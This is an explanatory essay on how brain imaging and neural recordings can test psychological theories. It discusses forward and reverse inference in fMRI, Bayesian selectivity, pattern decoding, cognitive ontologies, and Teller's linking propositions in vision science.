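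His example is recognition memory, the ability to tell that one has met something before. In a typical experiment, people study a list of words and later see those words mixed with new ones. For each word they recognise, they say whether they "remember" it, meaning that they can recall some detail of first seeing it, or just "know" that it was on the list. According to two-process theories, these answers draw on distinct forms of memory, usually called recollection and familiarity. According to one-process theories, each word has a single memory strength, and people say "remember" if it is above a high threshold, "know" if it is between that threshold and a lower one, and "new" if it is below both. Decades of behavioural experiments had not settled the matter. Some experimental changes affected "remember" and "know" answers differently, which looked like evidence for two processes, but one-process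 theorists could explain the same results by assuming that people can set the two thresholds independently.

Henson and colleagues scanned 11 volunteers as they made these judgments. The posterior cingulate, an area towards the back of the brain, was more active for "remember" than for "know", and the reverse was true of an area in the right frontal cortex. Both areas were more active for recognised words than for new ones.

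A strength theory has difficulty explaining this combination. If activity in a region simply rises with memory strength, it must be lowest for new words, higher for "know" and highest for "remember". The posterior cingulate fits that order, but the right frontal area is most active for "know". Both regions were more active for recognised words than for new ones, which rules out a single process that excites one region and suppresses the other. Such a process could also give "remember" and "know" opposite effects in the two regions, but it would make one region less active for recognised words than for new ones. Henson also wanted to exclude a explanation based on the blood supply responding more steeply in one region than in the other. A difference in steepness can change the size of the differences between conditions, but it can't reverse their order, and here the order of "remember" and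 "know" was reversed between the regions.

The inference requires only that the same mental process doesn't use different regions in different conditions of the same experiment, so researchers don't need to know what either region does. Henson conceded that imaging alone may be unable to confirm this. He treated it as a working assumption, to be judged by how well the field does with it.

Page's counterexample to this reasoning comes from hearing. High and low notes activate different places in the auditory cortex, which is arranged by pitch. Forward inference would therefore imply that they involve different functions, although both involve detecting a pitch. Detecting high notes and detecting low notes could be called different functions, but they would then differ by definition, and imaging would not be needed to show it. Page adds that people can only tell two things apart if their brains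 respond differently to them, so with a sufficiently precise scanner, forward inference would seem to produce an endless number of mental functions.

The objection shows that activity can differ because the brain is processing different things, even if the process is the same. It is weaker against the memory study, where all the items were words and a one-process theory of strength had implied a particular ordering. Page and Heit both note another weakness, that the inference works in only one direction. If the scans had revealed no difference, a two-process theorist could have said that the scanner wasn't sensitive enough.

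Henson's own follow-up exposed the most serious limitation. He and his colleagues wondered whether right frontal activity reflected checking rather than memory strength, since people who find a word familiar but can't recall seeing it may double-check before answering. In a new experiment, volunteers said whether each word was old or new and how confident they were. Right frontal activity was greatest for low-confidence answers, whether "old" or "new". A theorist could therefore keep a single memory strength and add a checking process that operates when the strength is close to the threshold.

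Henson pointed out that this is a third theory, with two processes, only one of which belongs to memory. The original scans had counted against the bare one-process theory, as intended, but they couldn't distinguish the two-process theory of memory from this third theory, which nobody had yet proposed. By 2006, later studies that controlled for decision-making had found different patterns in regions associated with familiarity and with recollection, and Henson took these results to favour two memory processes again.

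Mather, Cacioppo and Kanwisher (2013), in *How fMRI can inform cognitive theories*, defended a wider range of uses. They argued that imaging can help show whether a function has its own specialised region, whether a known marker of one mental process appears during another task, how distinctly the brain represents different kinds of stimulus, and whether two tasks share mechanisms. Only the first is about location for its own sake. The last is Henson's question, and Heit found studies of reasoning that address it well. Four teams had compared deduction, where a conclusion must follow from the premises, with induction, where it need only be probable. Three of them gave people the same arguments in both conditions and changed only the question. All four found some difference in activity, which is a problem for theories that explain both kinds of reasoning with a common set of processes.

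### Exemplars or prototypes

The theories in these examples are only roughly specified, which limits what they can predict. Page suspected that by the time psychologists had specified their theories well enough to predict an fMRI signal, they could tell the theories apart by behaviour alone. An experiment on categorisation suggests that behaviour is not always enough, even when theories are specified that well.

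Psychologists have argued for more than thirty years about what people store when they learn a category such as "bird". According to the *exemplar* theory, they store the individual birds they have met, and classify a new animal by its similarity to all of them. According to the *prototype* theory, they store a summary of a bird's typical features, and compare the new animal with it. Mack, Preston and Love (2013), in *Decoding the Brain's Algorithm for Categorization from Its Neural Implementation*, compared mathematical versions of the two theories using behaviour and brain activity.

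Twenty participants learned to sort nine objects into two categories, five in one and four in the other. They saw each object 20 times and were told after every answer whether they were right. Then, in the scanner, they sorted the same nine objects and seven new ones, 18 times each, without feedback. Mack and colleagues fitted both models to each person's answers during learning. Both models then accurately predicted the answers in the scanner, and one did better than the other for only one of the 20 people.

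The models give the same answers but reach them through different internal quantities. The team used one called *representational match*, the total similarity between the object on the screen and everything the model has stored. A made-up example shows how it can separate the models. Suppose objects have four features, each coded 1 or 0. Category A contains 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111, and category B contains their opposites, 0001, 0010, 0100 and 1000. The prototypes are then 1111 and 0000, which nobody has seen. Identical objects have a similarity of 1, and each feature on which two objects differ divides their similarity by four.

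| Object on the screen | Match, exemplar model | Match, prototype model | Answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 (seen before) | 1.38 | 0.27 | A |
| 1111 (never seen) | 1.06 | 1.00 | A |

Both models put both objects in category A. But the exemplar model calculates a greater match for the familiar object, because it has stored that object, while the prototype model calculates a much greater match for the unfamiliar one. If some pattern of brain activity tracks the match during the decision, it should indicate a greater match for the familiar object if the exemplar model is right, and for the unfamiliar object if the prototype model is right.

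Mack and colleagues therefore trained an algorithm to predict each model's match values from patterns of activity across the whole brain, and tested it on scans that weren't used in training. The predictions correlated at 0.67 with the exemplar model's values and at 0.46 with the prototype model's. A second measure, of how much information the brain patterns and the model shared, also ranked the exemplar model higher. On that measure, the exemplar model did better for 13 participants and the prototype model for one, and the other six showed no difference.

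The exemplar model's match values vary more, which could bias the method in its favour. To check, the team simulated sets of 5,000 voxels in which 5% carried the signal of one model and the rest carried noise. The method identified the correct model whichever one had supplied the signal. When the simulated signal came from prototypes, it shared 2.76 units of information with the prototype model and 0.01 with the exemplar model. The experiment thus avoids the consistency fallacy, because the data could have favoured prototypes and the method would have detected it. It also comes close to what Coltheart demanded in 2006, since both theories are psychological and imaging made one more plausible when behaviour had barely separated them.

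It still needed a linking proposition that brain activity during the decision reflects the quantity the decision depends on. Page's worry about unneeded activity applies here, because the participants had seen each of the nine objects 20 times before scanning and presumably recognised them. Someone who sorted objects by comparing them with a prototype might also have been reminded of particular objects, and her brain activity would then have looked more exemplar-like than her decision process was.

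Mack and colleagues acknowledged that their comparison holds only for the task, data and models they used, and that one study couldn't end the debate. They also noted that the prototype model's predictions were not completely at odds with the brain data. Later work supports this caution. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations*, a study of how people learn a single category of abstract patterns, found signs of both kinds of representation, in different regions and within the same individuals. *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior*, a 2026 study of concept learning in autistic adolescents, found four clusters of voxels that followed the prototype model and one that followed the exemplar model. Both studies used different tasks and participants from the original, so neither contradicts it. But the 2013 experiment compared only two theories, and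 neither was that people use both kinds of representation and rely on one or the other depending on the task.

### A test that both sides agreed on

A researcher who runs a test alone can choose the linking propositions that suit her. In an *adversarial collaboration*, supporters of rival theories and neutral researchers agree, before seeing any data, on what each theory predicts and which results would count against it. The Cogitate Consortium did this for two theories of consciousness. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

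According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and supporters expect to find the relevant network towards the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of information when a widespread network, in which the prefrontal cortex is especially important, suddenly amplifies and broadcasts it. Supporters call this amplification "ignition".

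The consortium recruited 256 participants. 120 had fMRI scans, and 102 had magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. All participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, which appeared in three orientations and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. They had to spot particular targets, and the consortium varied which categories were relevant to this task so that it could separate the effects of seeing a picture from those of doing the task. Teams with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. For fMRI and magnetoencephalography, they refined their methods on a third of the usable recordings and tested the theories on the rest.

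Workspace theory did worst on timing. When a picture vanishes, the viewer's conscious experience changes, so the theory predicts that the prefrontal cortex will ignite both when the picture appears and when it vanishes. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this double response in the main analysis. Weak equipment is unlikely to explain this, because the same analysis found double responses at ten electrodes in visual areas, and many prefrontal electrodes responded strongly when the pictures appeared. A looser exploratory search found one prefrontal electrode with a double response, but the response came earlier than the theory predicted.

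The theory also implies that whatever people consciously see should be detectable in the prefrontal cortex. Using signals from prefrontal electrodes, an algorithm could tell faces from objects about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, as the theory predicts. But the same signals did not show which way a face was pointing, although signals from the back of the brain did with about 95% accuracy. The prefrontal signals also did not show which particular face or object was on the screen, even though the participants were presumably conscious of these details.

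Integrated information theory passed the agreed test of duration, since 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was visible. But it also predicted that early visual areas would stay synchronised throughout with the areas that respond to faces or objects. The consortium found only brief synchronisation, at lower frequencies than predicted. This failure is easier to excuse than the missing second ignition, because doctors placed the electrodes for medical reasons and put only 12 in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Information about a face's orientation also faded after half a second even when the face stayed on the screen, which is harder to excuse.

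Some of the tests had little power to separate the theories. For example, adding prefrontal data to data from the back of the brain didn't help the algorithm identify what people were looking at. Integrated information theory predicted this, because it treats the prefrontal cortex as unnecessary. But the result also fits workspace theory, because the prefrontal cortex might broadcast information without adding any.

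The experiment produced no winner. Ferrante and colleagues set out what the neutral researchers saw as the main failures, gave the supporters of each theory space for their own interpretations, and invited readers to weigh the evidence. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), supporters of workspace theory have since published their own reading of the same data, which the consortium had warned might happen. The experiment tested claims about where and when the brain implements each theory, but not the mathematical or computational ideas at the theory's core. A theorist can therefore give up a claim about the prefrontal cortex or about synchronisation and keep the theory. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) set out a plan for further tests in monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

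### What a failed prediction removes

In all these cases, the researchers derived a prediction from a theory and a linking proposition together. If the prediction fails, at least one of the two is wrong, but logic alone can't determine which. How strongly the failure counts against the theory depends on how well established the linking proposition was beforehand.

Suppose, for illustration, that a theory has a 50% chance of being true. The predicted result is certain if both the theory and the linking proposition are true, and otherwise occurs half the time. If the prediction fails and researchers had been 95% sure of the linking proposition, the theory's probability drops from 50% to about 5%. If they had been only 60% sure, it drops to about 29%. Blaming the linking proposition may therefore be reasonable at 60% but hard to justify at 95%. Getting supporters to agree to the linking proposition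 in advance helps because they can't easily decide afterwards that it was always doubtful.

Imaging can therefore count heavily against a theory, but it is much harder to use it to show that a theory is necessary, meaning that no other theory is compatible with the evidence. Heit extends the Bayesian calculation to any number of theories, which shows why. Suppose three theories of reasoning are equally probable, one with a single process and two with different pairs of processes. A clear difference between two tasks has a probability of 0.1 under the single-process theory and 0.8 under each of the others. If the difference appears, the probability of the single-process theory falls from 33% to about 6%. The other two rise to about 47% each, so the result doesn't help to decide between them. Heit found this pattern in studies that compared if-then arguments with arguments about relations such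 as relative position. The results counted against simple theories in which one mechanism handles all deduction, but they fitted several theories with more than one mechanism.

Further experiments can distinguish between the remaining theories if they disagree about something a scanner can detect. The calculation also assumes that the true theory is among those being compared. Moore's experimenter could finish her work because she knew in advance how many states the machine had, and therefore which machines were possible. Henson had no equivalent list of possible theories when he scanned his 11 volunteers, and he had not yet thought of the theory that would next explain his data.

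## Can a mental process be inferred from brain activity?

Henson could use scans to test theories of memory without knowing what the posterior cingulate does, but other researchers often rely on knowing a region's function. They see activity in the region, recall earlier studies in which it was active during some mental process, and conclude that their own volunteers were engaged in the same process. This is called reverse inference. In 2006, the psychologist Russell Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of it in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*

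In one of his examples, people played an economic game in which they could punish players who cheated them. When they did, the scans showed activity in the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain that other studies had linked to reward, so the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. Another team scanned rats and found more activity in the striatum when the rats suckled pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling is more rewarding.

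### Why the deduction fails

Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, another structure deep in the brain. But *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* warns that someone with an active amygdala may not be afraid or looking at a frightened face, because learning, surprise and attention activate it too. Inferring fear from the activity is a logical mistake, like assuming that the clerk is sorting papers because her desk lamp is on. The lamp is always on when she sorts, but it may also be on while she eats lunch. The inference would be valid if she used the lamp only for sorting. Similarly, Poldrack points out that a mental process can be validly inferred from activity in a region that is active if and only if that process occurs.

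Psychologists who never use a scanner can make this mistake too. In *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) give the example of people who respond more slowly when they have more items to hold in memory. They may also respond more slowly when the shapes on a screen are smaller, but few psychologists would conclude that small shapes put a greater load on memory.

A deductively invalid inference can still provide reasonable evidence for its conclusion. It can also suggest an idea worth testing, which is much less demanding. In *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Calzavarini and Cevolani call this second use "weak" reverse inference. They call the inference "strong" when the brain activity is supposed to justify accepting the conclusion, which requires some estimate of how good the evidence is.

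### Poldrack's calculation

Poldrack used Bayes's theorem to make this estimate. Let *L* mean that a language process is occurring and *A* that a certain region is active. Then

P(*L* | *A*) = P(*A* | *L*) P(*L*) / [P(*A* | *L*) P(*L*) + P(*A* | not *L*) P(not *L*)].

P(*L*) is the *prior*, the probability before anyone looks at the scan that language is involved. P(*L* | *A*) is the *posterior*, the updated probability once the activity is known.

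Poldrack examined whether activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe long associated with speech, indicates that a person is using language. He searched the BrainMap database, which then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, for activity within a 20-millimetre cube in that region.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
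| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

Broca's area, a well-known language region, was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and in 199 of 2,353 comparisons that did not involve language (8.5%). If the prior probability that a comparison involves language is 50%, activity in this region raises it to 0.191 / (0.191 + 0.085), or about 69%.

The ratio of 19.1% to 8.5%, about 2.26, is the *Bayes factor*. It measures the region's *selectivity*, or how much more often the region is active when the process occurs than when it doesn't. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong. Poldrack also tried other cube sizes and found that smaller cubes were more selective. The table below applies the theorem to three of his cubes and to an imaginary region that is far more selective.

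| Region | Bayes factor | Posterior if prior is 20% | If 50% | If 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mm cube | 1.7 | 30% | 63% | 87% |
| 20 mm cube | 2.26 | 36% | 69% | 90% |
| 4 mm cube | 4.5 | 53% | 82% | 95% |
| Imaginary selective region | 20 | 83% | 95% | 99% |

The high posteriors on the right come more from the prior than from the scan. A researcher who gives people sentences to read can be confident without a scan that they are using language. Researchers are more likely to use reverse inference when the task wasn't designed to involve the process, and then the prior is usually low. For instance, if the prior is 27%, the share of language comparisons in the database, activity in the 20-millimetre cube raises the probability of language to only 45%. Researchers also can't always choose a tiny cube, since what they call Broca's area is often about as big as a 28-millimetre one.

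The accuracy of these figures is limited by the database. Its entries reflect what researchers chose to study, and "language" is a very broad label for what their volunteers were doing. Poldrack offered the calculation as a proof of concept and suggested that networks of regions might prove more selective than single regions.

### A dispute about pain

Neurosynth, a later and much larger database, automatically collects the locations of brain activity reported in more than 14,000 studies, along with the terms that each paper uses often. In 2015, Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used it to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline of the brain, is selective for pain. Many tasks activate this region, including ones that involve conflict or deliberate control. Lieberman and Eisenberger found that the region was more strongly associated, statistically,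 with pain than with any of these, and further analyses ranked pain above every other term in the database.

Lieberman and Eisenberger had ranked the terms by *z*-scores, which measure how confident one can be that an association exists. Calzavarini and Cevolani recount that Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, objected that these were the wrong numbers to compare. Yarkoni points out in *Still not selective* that a *z*-score of 12.4 is highly significant but doesn't show whether the probability of pain, given the activity, is closer to 95% or to 25%.

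A region can have a high *z*-score for a mental process even when few of the studies that report activity there concern that process. Suppose, for illustration, that 350 of 10,000 studies concern pain, matching the 3.5% that Yarkoni reported, and that a region is active in 30% of the pain studies and 15% of the rest. The *z*-score is then above 7, so chance is not a credible explanation for the difference. But 105 pain studies and about 1,448 others report activity there, so only 7% of the studies with activity concern pain. With Neurosynth's default prior of 50%, the probability of pain given activity would be 67%. Yarkoni saw no reason to think that either prior matches how often the process really occurs, because the number of papers about pain depends on what scientists find interesting.

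### Asking a narrower question

In a 2014 paper, the psychologist Florian Hutzler argued that reverse inference is much stronger if researchers calculate the probabilities for one task instead of for every task in a database. Suppose a region is active 70% of the time when people recognise strings of letters and 40% of the time otherwise, because it also responds to pictures, tools and faces. The Bayes factor is 70/40, or only 1.75. But in a reading task with no pictures, the region might be active only 10% of the time when people aren't recognising letter strings, which would raise the factor to 70/10, or 7.

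In his reply, *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, Poldrack (2013) accepted the analysis. He objected only that researchers rarely have earlier data from a very similar task, and that they use reverse inference mostly where they don't know what to expect. So the repair is sound, but it doesn't justify most of the inferences he had criticised.

In 2014, the philosopher Edouard Machery proposed a different change, which was to compare how probable the activity is under two specific hypotheses and leave out the priors. A region can help decide between the two even if it is active in hundreds of other tasks. This method suits the recommendation in *There and Up Again* (Del Pinal and Nathan, 2013) to use imaging to choose between rival accounts of one ability.

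Their main example is moral judgment. Most people say they would divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. But most would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it, although the numbers are the same. One hypothesis is that people follow a rule against using a person directly as a means. The other is that the thought of pushing him sets off a negative emotion that interrupts the counting of lives. In 2001, Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people as they considered such dilemmas. Cases like the footbridge produced more activity in several regions that the researchers associated with emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate.

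The posterior cingulate was also more active for "remember" answers in Henson's memory study. On Machery's approach, that doesn't matter as long as none of the competing hypotheses is that the footbridge case reminds people of something. But the approach gives a researcher no way to detect that she has left out the right hypothesis. The ratio also depends on which by-products each hypothesis predicts. People who refuse to push the man because of a rule might still feel horrified. Both hypotheses would then predict emotional activity, and the ratio would be close to 1 even if the inference to emotion is correct.

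Del Pinal and Nathan recognise this and rely partly on a second result, that regions associated with applying rules were not more active in the footbridge case. They also cite evidence from outside the scanner, such as an experiment in which people became more willing to push the man after researchers put them in a good mood. That is much better evidence that emotion influences the decision than the scans alone provide. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* quotes a verdict that the scans are "an extremely weak test" of Greene's theory if the regions have no specific emotional or cognitive function.

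### Decoding patterns

The inferences discussed so far rely on whether one region is active. *Pattern decoding* uses the activity of many voxels together. A researcher scans people while they look at, say, faces and houses, and labels each scan "face" or "house". A program called a *classifier* multiplies each voxel's signal by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the total tends to be above some threshold for faces and below it for houses. The researcher then tests the classifier on scans not used in training. If it labels them correctly more often than chance, the patterns carry information about what people saw.

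Classifying patterns of brain activity can identify a mental process when activity in a single region cannot, because the same region may be active for both faces and houses but in different patterns. This method also estimates the probability the inference requires, which is how likely it is that a person was doing something given their brain activity. Schwartz, Thirion and Varoquaux (2013), in *Mapping cognitive ontologies to and from the brain*, tested this approach on 3,826 brain maps from 486 people across 19 studies. They trained classifiers on all but one study and tested them on the remaining one. The better classifiers performed better than chance, though they were less reliable for labels with few examples.

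Leaving out a whole study was essential because two maps from the same study resembled each other more than two maps of the same kind of task from different studies. Without this precaution, a classifier could easily have learned to recognise laboratories instead of tasks. Even with it, a classifier can only output the labels it was trained on. If someone listens to music in the scanner, a classifier trained on faces and houses will still output "face" or "house".

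The inference also depends on what the labels describe. Schwartz and colleagues used labels for what the experimenter presented and asked for, such as "words", "auditory" and "button press", because studies have these in common even when they share no obvious mental process. Decoding "words" from a scan therefore shows that the person was given words, but not whether she sounded them out or recognised them whole.

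The philosophers J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein raised a deeper objection in *Decoding the Brain* (2019). A classifier shows only that a researcher can extract some information from a pattern of activity, not that any other part of the brain does. Yet neuroscientists often assume that if they can decode the information, the pattern represents it for the brain. Suppose the clerk's chair creaks whenever she reaches for the far end of the stack. Someone in the corridor could learn to tell from the creaks how badly shuffled the papers were, even if she never notices them. Similarly, cells in the eye must carry enough information to distinguish a face from a house, since everything a person sees comes through them, but nobody concludes that the eye recognises faces.

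Some defenders of decoding answer that the usual classifiers only add up weighted signals, roughly as a neuron does with its inputs, so another part of the brain could easily read the same information. That makes it possible that the brain uses the information, but doesn't show that it does. A link with behaviour would be better evidence. If people answer "face" faster and more accurately when the classifier's total is furthest above the threshold, the pattern is probably related to how they decide.

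This is evidence, but it is correlational. More alert people might produce clearer patterns and faster answers without either causing the other. Response times can also mislead because the fMRI signal adds up over time. Poldrack and Yarkoni note that whatever makes a region work longer tends to increase its signal, so a larger signal may result from a slow response rather than cause it.

In the 2025 consciousness experiment by Ferrante and colleagues, an algorithm could decode a face's orientation from electrodes at the back of the brain. This rules out any theory on which those areas carry no information about orientation, but it doesn't reveal how the visual system works out the orientation, or whether the person's experience depends on the signals the algorithm used. The failure to decode orientation from the prefrontal cortex establishes even less, because the information might be in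 cells the electrodes didn't reach. An accurate decoder predicts what someone is seeing, so it can be an excellent descriptive theory without being an explanatory one.

### What the mental terms refer to

All these methods assume that terms such as "attention" and "memory" refer to something definite. In *The New Phrenology* (2001), Uttal contrasted psychologists with butterfly collectors, who can at least catch what they classify. In a passage that Poldrack and Yarkoni quote, he wrote that psychologists' constructs "are invented ad lib and ad hoc", with too little thought about whether anyone could define them precisely.

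His complaint affects how the Bayes factor should be read. Suppose that half the "attention" studies in a database involve staying alert and the other half involve picking out one voice in a noisy room. A region is active in 80% of the alertness studies, 10% of the voice studies, and 20% of all other studies. It is therefore active in 45% of the attention studies overall, which gives a Bayes factor of 2.25 for "attention". But compared with the other studies, the factor is 4 for alertness and 0.5 for picking out a voice. Activity in the region is evidence for alertness and against picking out a voice, so 2.25 is wrong for both. A larger database would make that estimate more precise without separating the two processes. Forward inference has a similar problem, since two tasks may produce different activity because one label covers two processes, or similar activity because two labels cover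 the same process.

Poldrack regards this as a problem that scientists can work on. In 2006 he called for an *ontology* of cognition, a formal list of mental processes that defines them and states how they relate, like the one geneticists use to describe what genes do. Biologists writing about a protein can check its number in a shared database to make sure they mean the same one, but psychologists have no such check for mental processes. Poldrack and Yarkoni found more than 1,800 papers with the phrase "working memory task" in the title or abstract. Many researchers who use the phrase may not realise that they are making a theoretical claim, that the task isolates a process called working memory. In 99 abstracts the phrase was "N-back working memory task". In the N-back task, people say whether an item matches one shown a certain number of steps earlier, and there is serious doubt about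 whether this measures working memory well.

Poldrack helped to start the Cognitive Atlas, a project to build such an ontology. A shared vocabulary would help researchers to notice when they disagree, and to keep a task separate from the process it is supposed to measure. But the brain may not be organised in the same way as the vocabulary. Researchers could revise their definitions until each process matches a region or network, but they would then need new data to show that the match is real.

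In a 2004 review essay on Uttal's book, Anthony Landreth and Robert Richardson replied that behaviour already constrains terms such as "working memory". The example of the N-back task supports their reply. Psychologists came to doubt that the task measures working memory partly by comparing people's scores on it with their scores on other tests of working memory. Those comparisons could not have raised doubts if "working memory" could mean anything. Uttal could not easily dismiss such evidence, because he wanted psychology to rest on measurements of behaviour.

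The reply counters the charge that mental terms are arbitrary, but it leaves open whether they correspond to units of brain organisation. "Sorting" is a good term for what the clerk does, and an observer can test whether she has done it, although no single object in her office does the sorting. If "memory" is like that, psychologists can keep using the term, but they should not expect to find a region whose activity reveals that someone is remembering.

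## Does a resemblance between neural activity and experience explain the experience?

Vision researchers have found many cases in which a graph of nerve cell activity has much the same shape as a graph of what people see. *Linking propositions* (1984), by the American vision scientist Davida Teller, examines arguments that the activity explains the experience because the graphs are similar. Noë and Thompson reprinted the paper in their anthology *Vision and Mind* (2002). Vision researchers had relied on linking propositions for generations, often without stating them, whereas Roskies had to ask psychologists to add one to their theories.

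### Teller's five families

A proposition of the form "φ implies ψ", where φ is a feature of a person's neural states and ψ is a feature of her experience, entails "not ψ implies not φ". It does not entail the converse, "ψ implies φ", which needs its own defence. Teller sorted the general linking propositions into four families with this structure, and added a fifth that lacks it.

The *identity* family has the firmest logic. If two stimuli put the nervous system into identical states, the person has identical sensations. So if she can tell the stimuli apart, her neural states must have differed somewhere. Hardly any vision scientist would dispute this reasoning. But brain activity is noisy and no two states are exactly alike, so researchers have to compare them statistically over many trials.

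The converse, that identical sensations imply identical neural states, is riskier, but it led to a discovery about colour. A mixture of red and green light can look exactly like a pure yellow light. If the sensations are the same, the signals must have become the same somewhere in the visual system. This suggested that the eye has only a few kinds of colour receptor, each of which loses information about wavelength.

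The signals only have to match by the time they reach what Teller and her colleague Edward Pugh called the *bridge locus*, the set of neurons whose activity is the immediate basis of what a person sees. Nobody knows where these neurons are. In a later retrospective, the neuroscientist Anthony Movshon doubted that the idea is precise enough to be useful, because any such neurons probably belong to a "tangled web of representations".

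The *similarity* family links similar neural states to similar sensations. Light from both ends of the spectrum looks reddish, so researchers assume that the two neural codes have something in common. The *mutual exclusivity* family links neural states that can't occur together to sensations that never occur together. People don't ordinarily see a reddish green, which suggests that red and green correspond to opposite states of one channel. In 1983, however, two researchers reported that some people saw one under highly unnatural conditions, so the exclusion may happen at an early stage rather than at the bridge locus. The *simplicity* family links simple signals to simple sensations, such as a yellow with no trace of red or green. Teller thought this family weak because scientists disagree about what is simple and change their minds from one decade to the next.

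In the fifth family, *analogy*, the rule is that if φ "looks like" ψ, then φ explains ψ. An ambitious version is Wolfgang Köhler's theory that electric fields in the brain have the same form as what a person perceives. The rule has no contrapositive to test, and using it means inferring a cause directly from a likeness.

Some analogies are nevertheless good. In dim light, people see some wavelengths better than others, and their sensitivity curve matches the absorption curve of the pigment rhodopsin, after correcting for light lost elsewhere in the eye. The match is convincing because there is an independent reason for it. Rhodopsin is the pigment that absorbs light in the receptors people use in dim light, and people can't see light that no pigment has absorbed.

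### What an argument from resemblance needs

Teller's example of a poor analogy is the textbook explanation of Mach bands. Where a gradual change from dark to light begins and ends, people see a thin dark band and a thin bright one that are not in the picture. Several researchers showed cats a pattern of this kind while recording from retinal ganglion cells, which carry the eye's output to the brain. Some of these researchers found a dip and a peak in firing at about the places where people see the bands.

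The explanation assumes that the firing rates along a row of these cells determine the brightness a person sees at each point. If so, the dip and the peak in firing should be largest when the bands are most prominent, and should vanish when people stop reporting the bands. Firing should also track the brightness of isolated spots, fine stripes and anything else whose brightness people can judge. Teller objected that without such checks the assumption is too ad hoc to explain much.

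The evidence for the row of cells is also indirect. Researchers usually record from one cell, move the pattern across it in steps, and treat the results as if they came from many identical cells side by side. If the dip were from 50 impulses a second to 45, but neighbouring cells differed from each other by 20 for unrelated reasons, the row would have no clear dip for the brain to use.

Even if the row does have one, the retina is a long way from the bridge locus. The explanation also needs the assumption that no later stage destroys the pattern, which Teller calls "nothing mucks it up". Without an account of those stages, she wrote, the explanation amounts to a little man inside the head who looks down at the ganglion cells and sees Mach bands.

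She made a different complaint about "line detectors". Some cells in the visual cortex fire fastest when a bar at a particular angle appears in a particular place, so textbooks described their job as signalling such bars. By the same reasoning, a colour receptor that responds best to light of 570 nanometres would be a 570-nanometre detector. But a brighter light of another wavelength produces the same response, so the receptor can't signal any wavelength by itself. Peter Lennie and Movshon found the same ambiguity in the visual cortex of cats, where striped patterns that differed in angle, spacing and contrast could produce identical responses from one cell.

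The two textbook explanations also contradict each other. In the account of Mach bands, each level of firing stands for a different brightness, but in the account of line detectors, all that matters is whether the cell is firing hard. Researchers who can choose a new rule for interpreting firing with each illusion can find a resemblance in almost every case.

An argument from resemblance therefore needs several further assumptions. The activity must follow the experience across a wide range of conditions, including those in which the experience disappears. The cells must be uniform enough to carry the pattern, and later stages must preserve it. Those stages must also respond to the quantity the researcher has plotted, by a rule that works for other experiences too. Teller thought experiments could test many such claims. She added that even a link that passed such tests would be an "empirically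 validated" analogy, and people would still have to judge its value as an explanation.

### The spots in the Hermann grid

Another famous textbook explanation, that of the Hermann grid, failed on these grounds. In the grid, white lines cross at right angles on a black background. Most people see faint dark spots at the crossings, except at the one they are looking at directly.

In 1960, Günter Baumgartner explained the spots using the *receptive fields* of retinal ganglion cells. A cell's receptive field is the patch of the scene to which it responds. In the cells relevant here, light at the centre of the patch increases firing, and light in the surrounding ring reduces it. Suppose that a lit centre adds 20 impulses a second and that each stretch of white line passing through the ring subtracts 3. A cell centred on a line between two crossings has two such stretches in its ring and fires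 14 times a second, while a cell centred on a crossing has four and fires 8 times a second. If lower firing means a darker appearance, the crossings should look darker than the lines. At the centre of gaze, receptive fields are small enough for both centre and ring to fit within the width of a line, which would explain why a spot vanishes when someone looks straight at it.

The vision researcher János Geier and colleagues bent the lines into gentle waves but kept the crossings at right angles. They presented the result at a conference in 2004 and published a full article, *Straightness as the main factor of the Hermann grid illusion*, in 2008. Four stretches of line still pass through the ring at each crossing, so the theory still gives 14 and 8 and predicts that the spots will remain, but they disappeared. The conference abstract, which Bach reproduces in *Grid Illusions, curved, Hermann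 Grid*, is based on measurements with 29 people. An amplitude of less than a tenth of the waves' length was enough to remove the spots. For waves that repeat every five centimetres, that is less than five millimetres.

Bach thinks this refutes the theory, which he had never found sufficient. The retina filters every image by centre and ring in the same way, but people don't see spots in all of them. The cortex must therefore normally correct for the filtering, and a theory needs to explain why the correction fails for this grid. His objection is an example of Teller's point about the later stages.

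Howe and Livingstone (2007), in *The Use of the Cancellation Technique to Quantify the Hermann Grid Illusion*, confirmed the disappearance with four observers, one an author and three unaware of the purpose of the research. All four readily saw smudges in the ordinary grid, and none saw any when the lines were wavy or knotted.

Howe and Livingstone's main result was that several earlier studies of the illusion had measured a different effect. Those studies placed a white disc on a crossing and dimmed it until it disappeared, taking the brightness at which it vanished as a measure of how dark the illusory smudge was. But the disc was just as hard to detect in the wavy and knotted grids, where there was no smudge. Howe and Livingstone also ruled out the possibility that these grids had smudges too faint to notice, because smudges that faint couldn't have hidden the disc so well. A researcher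 who plotted the earlier data against the firing of retinal cells might have found a close resemblance to something other than the Hermann grid illusion.

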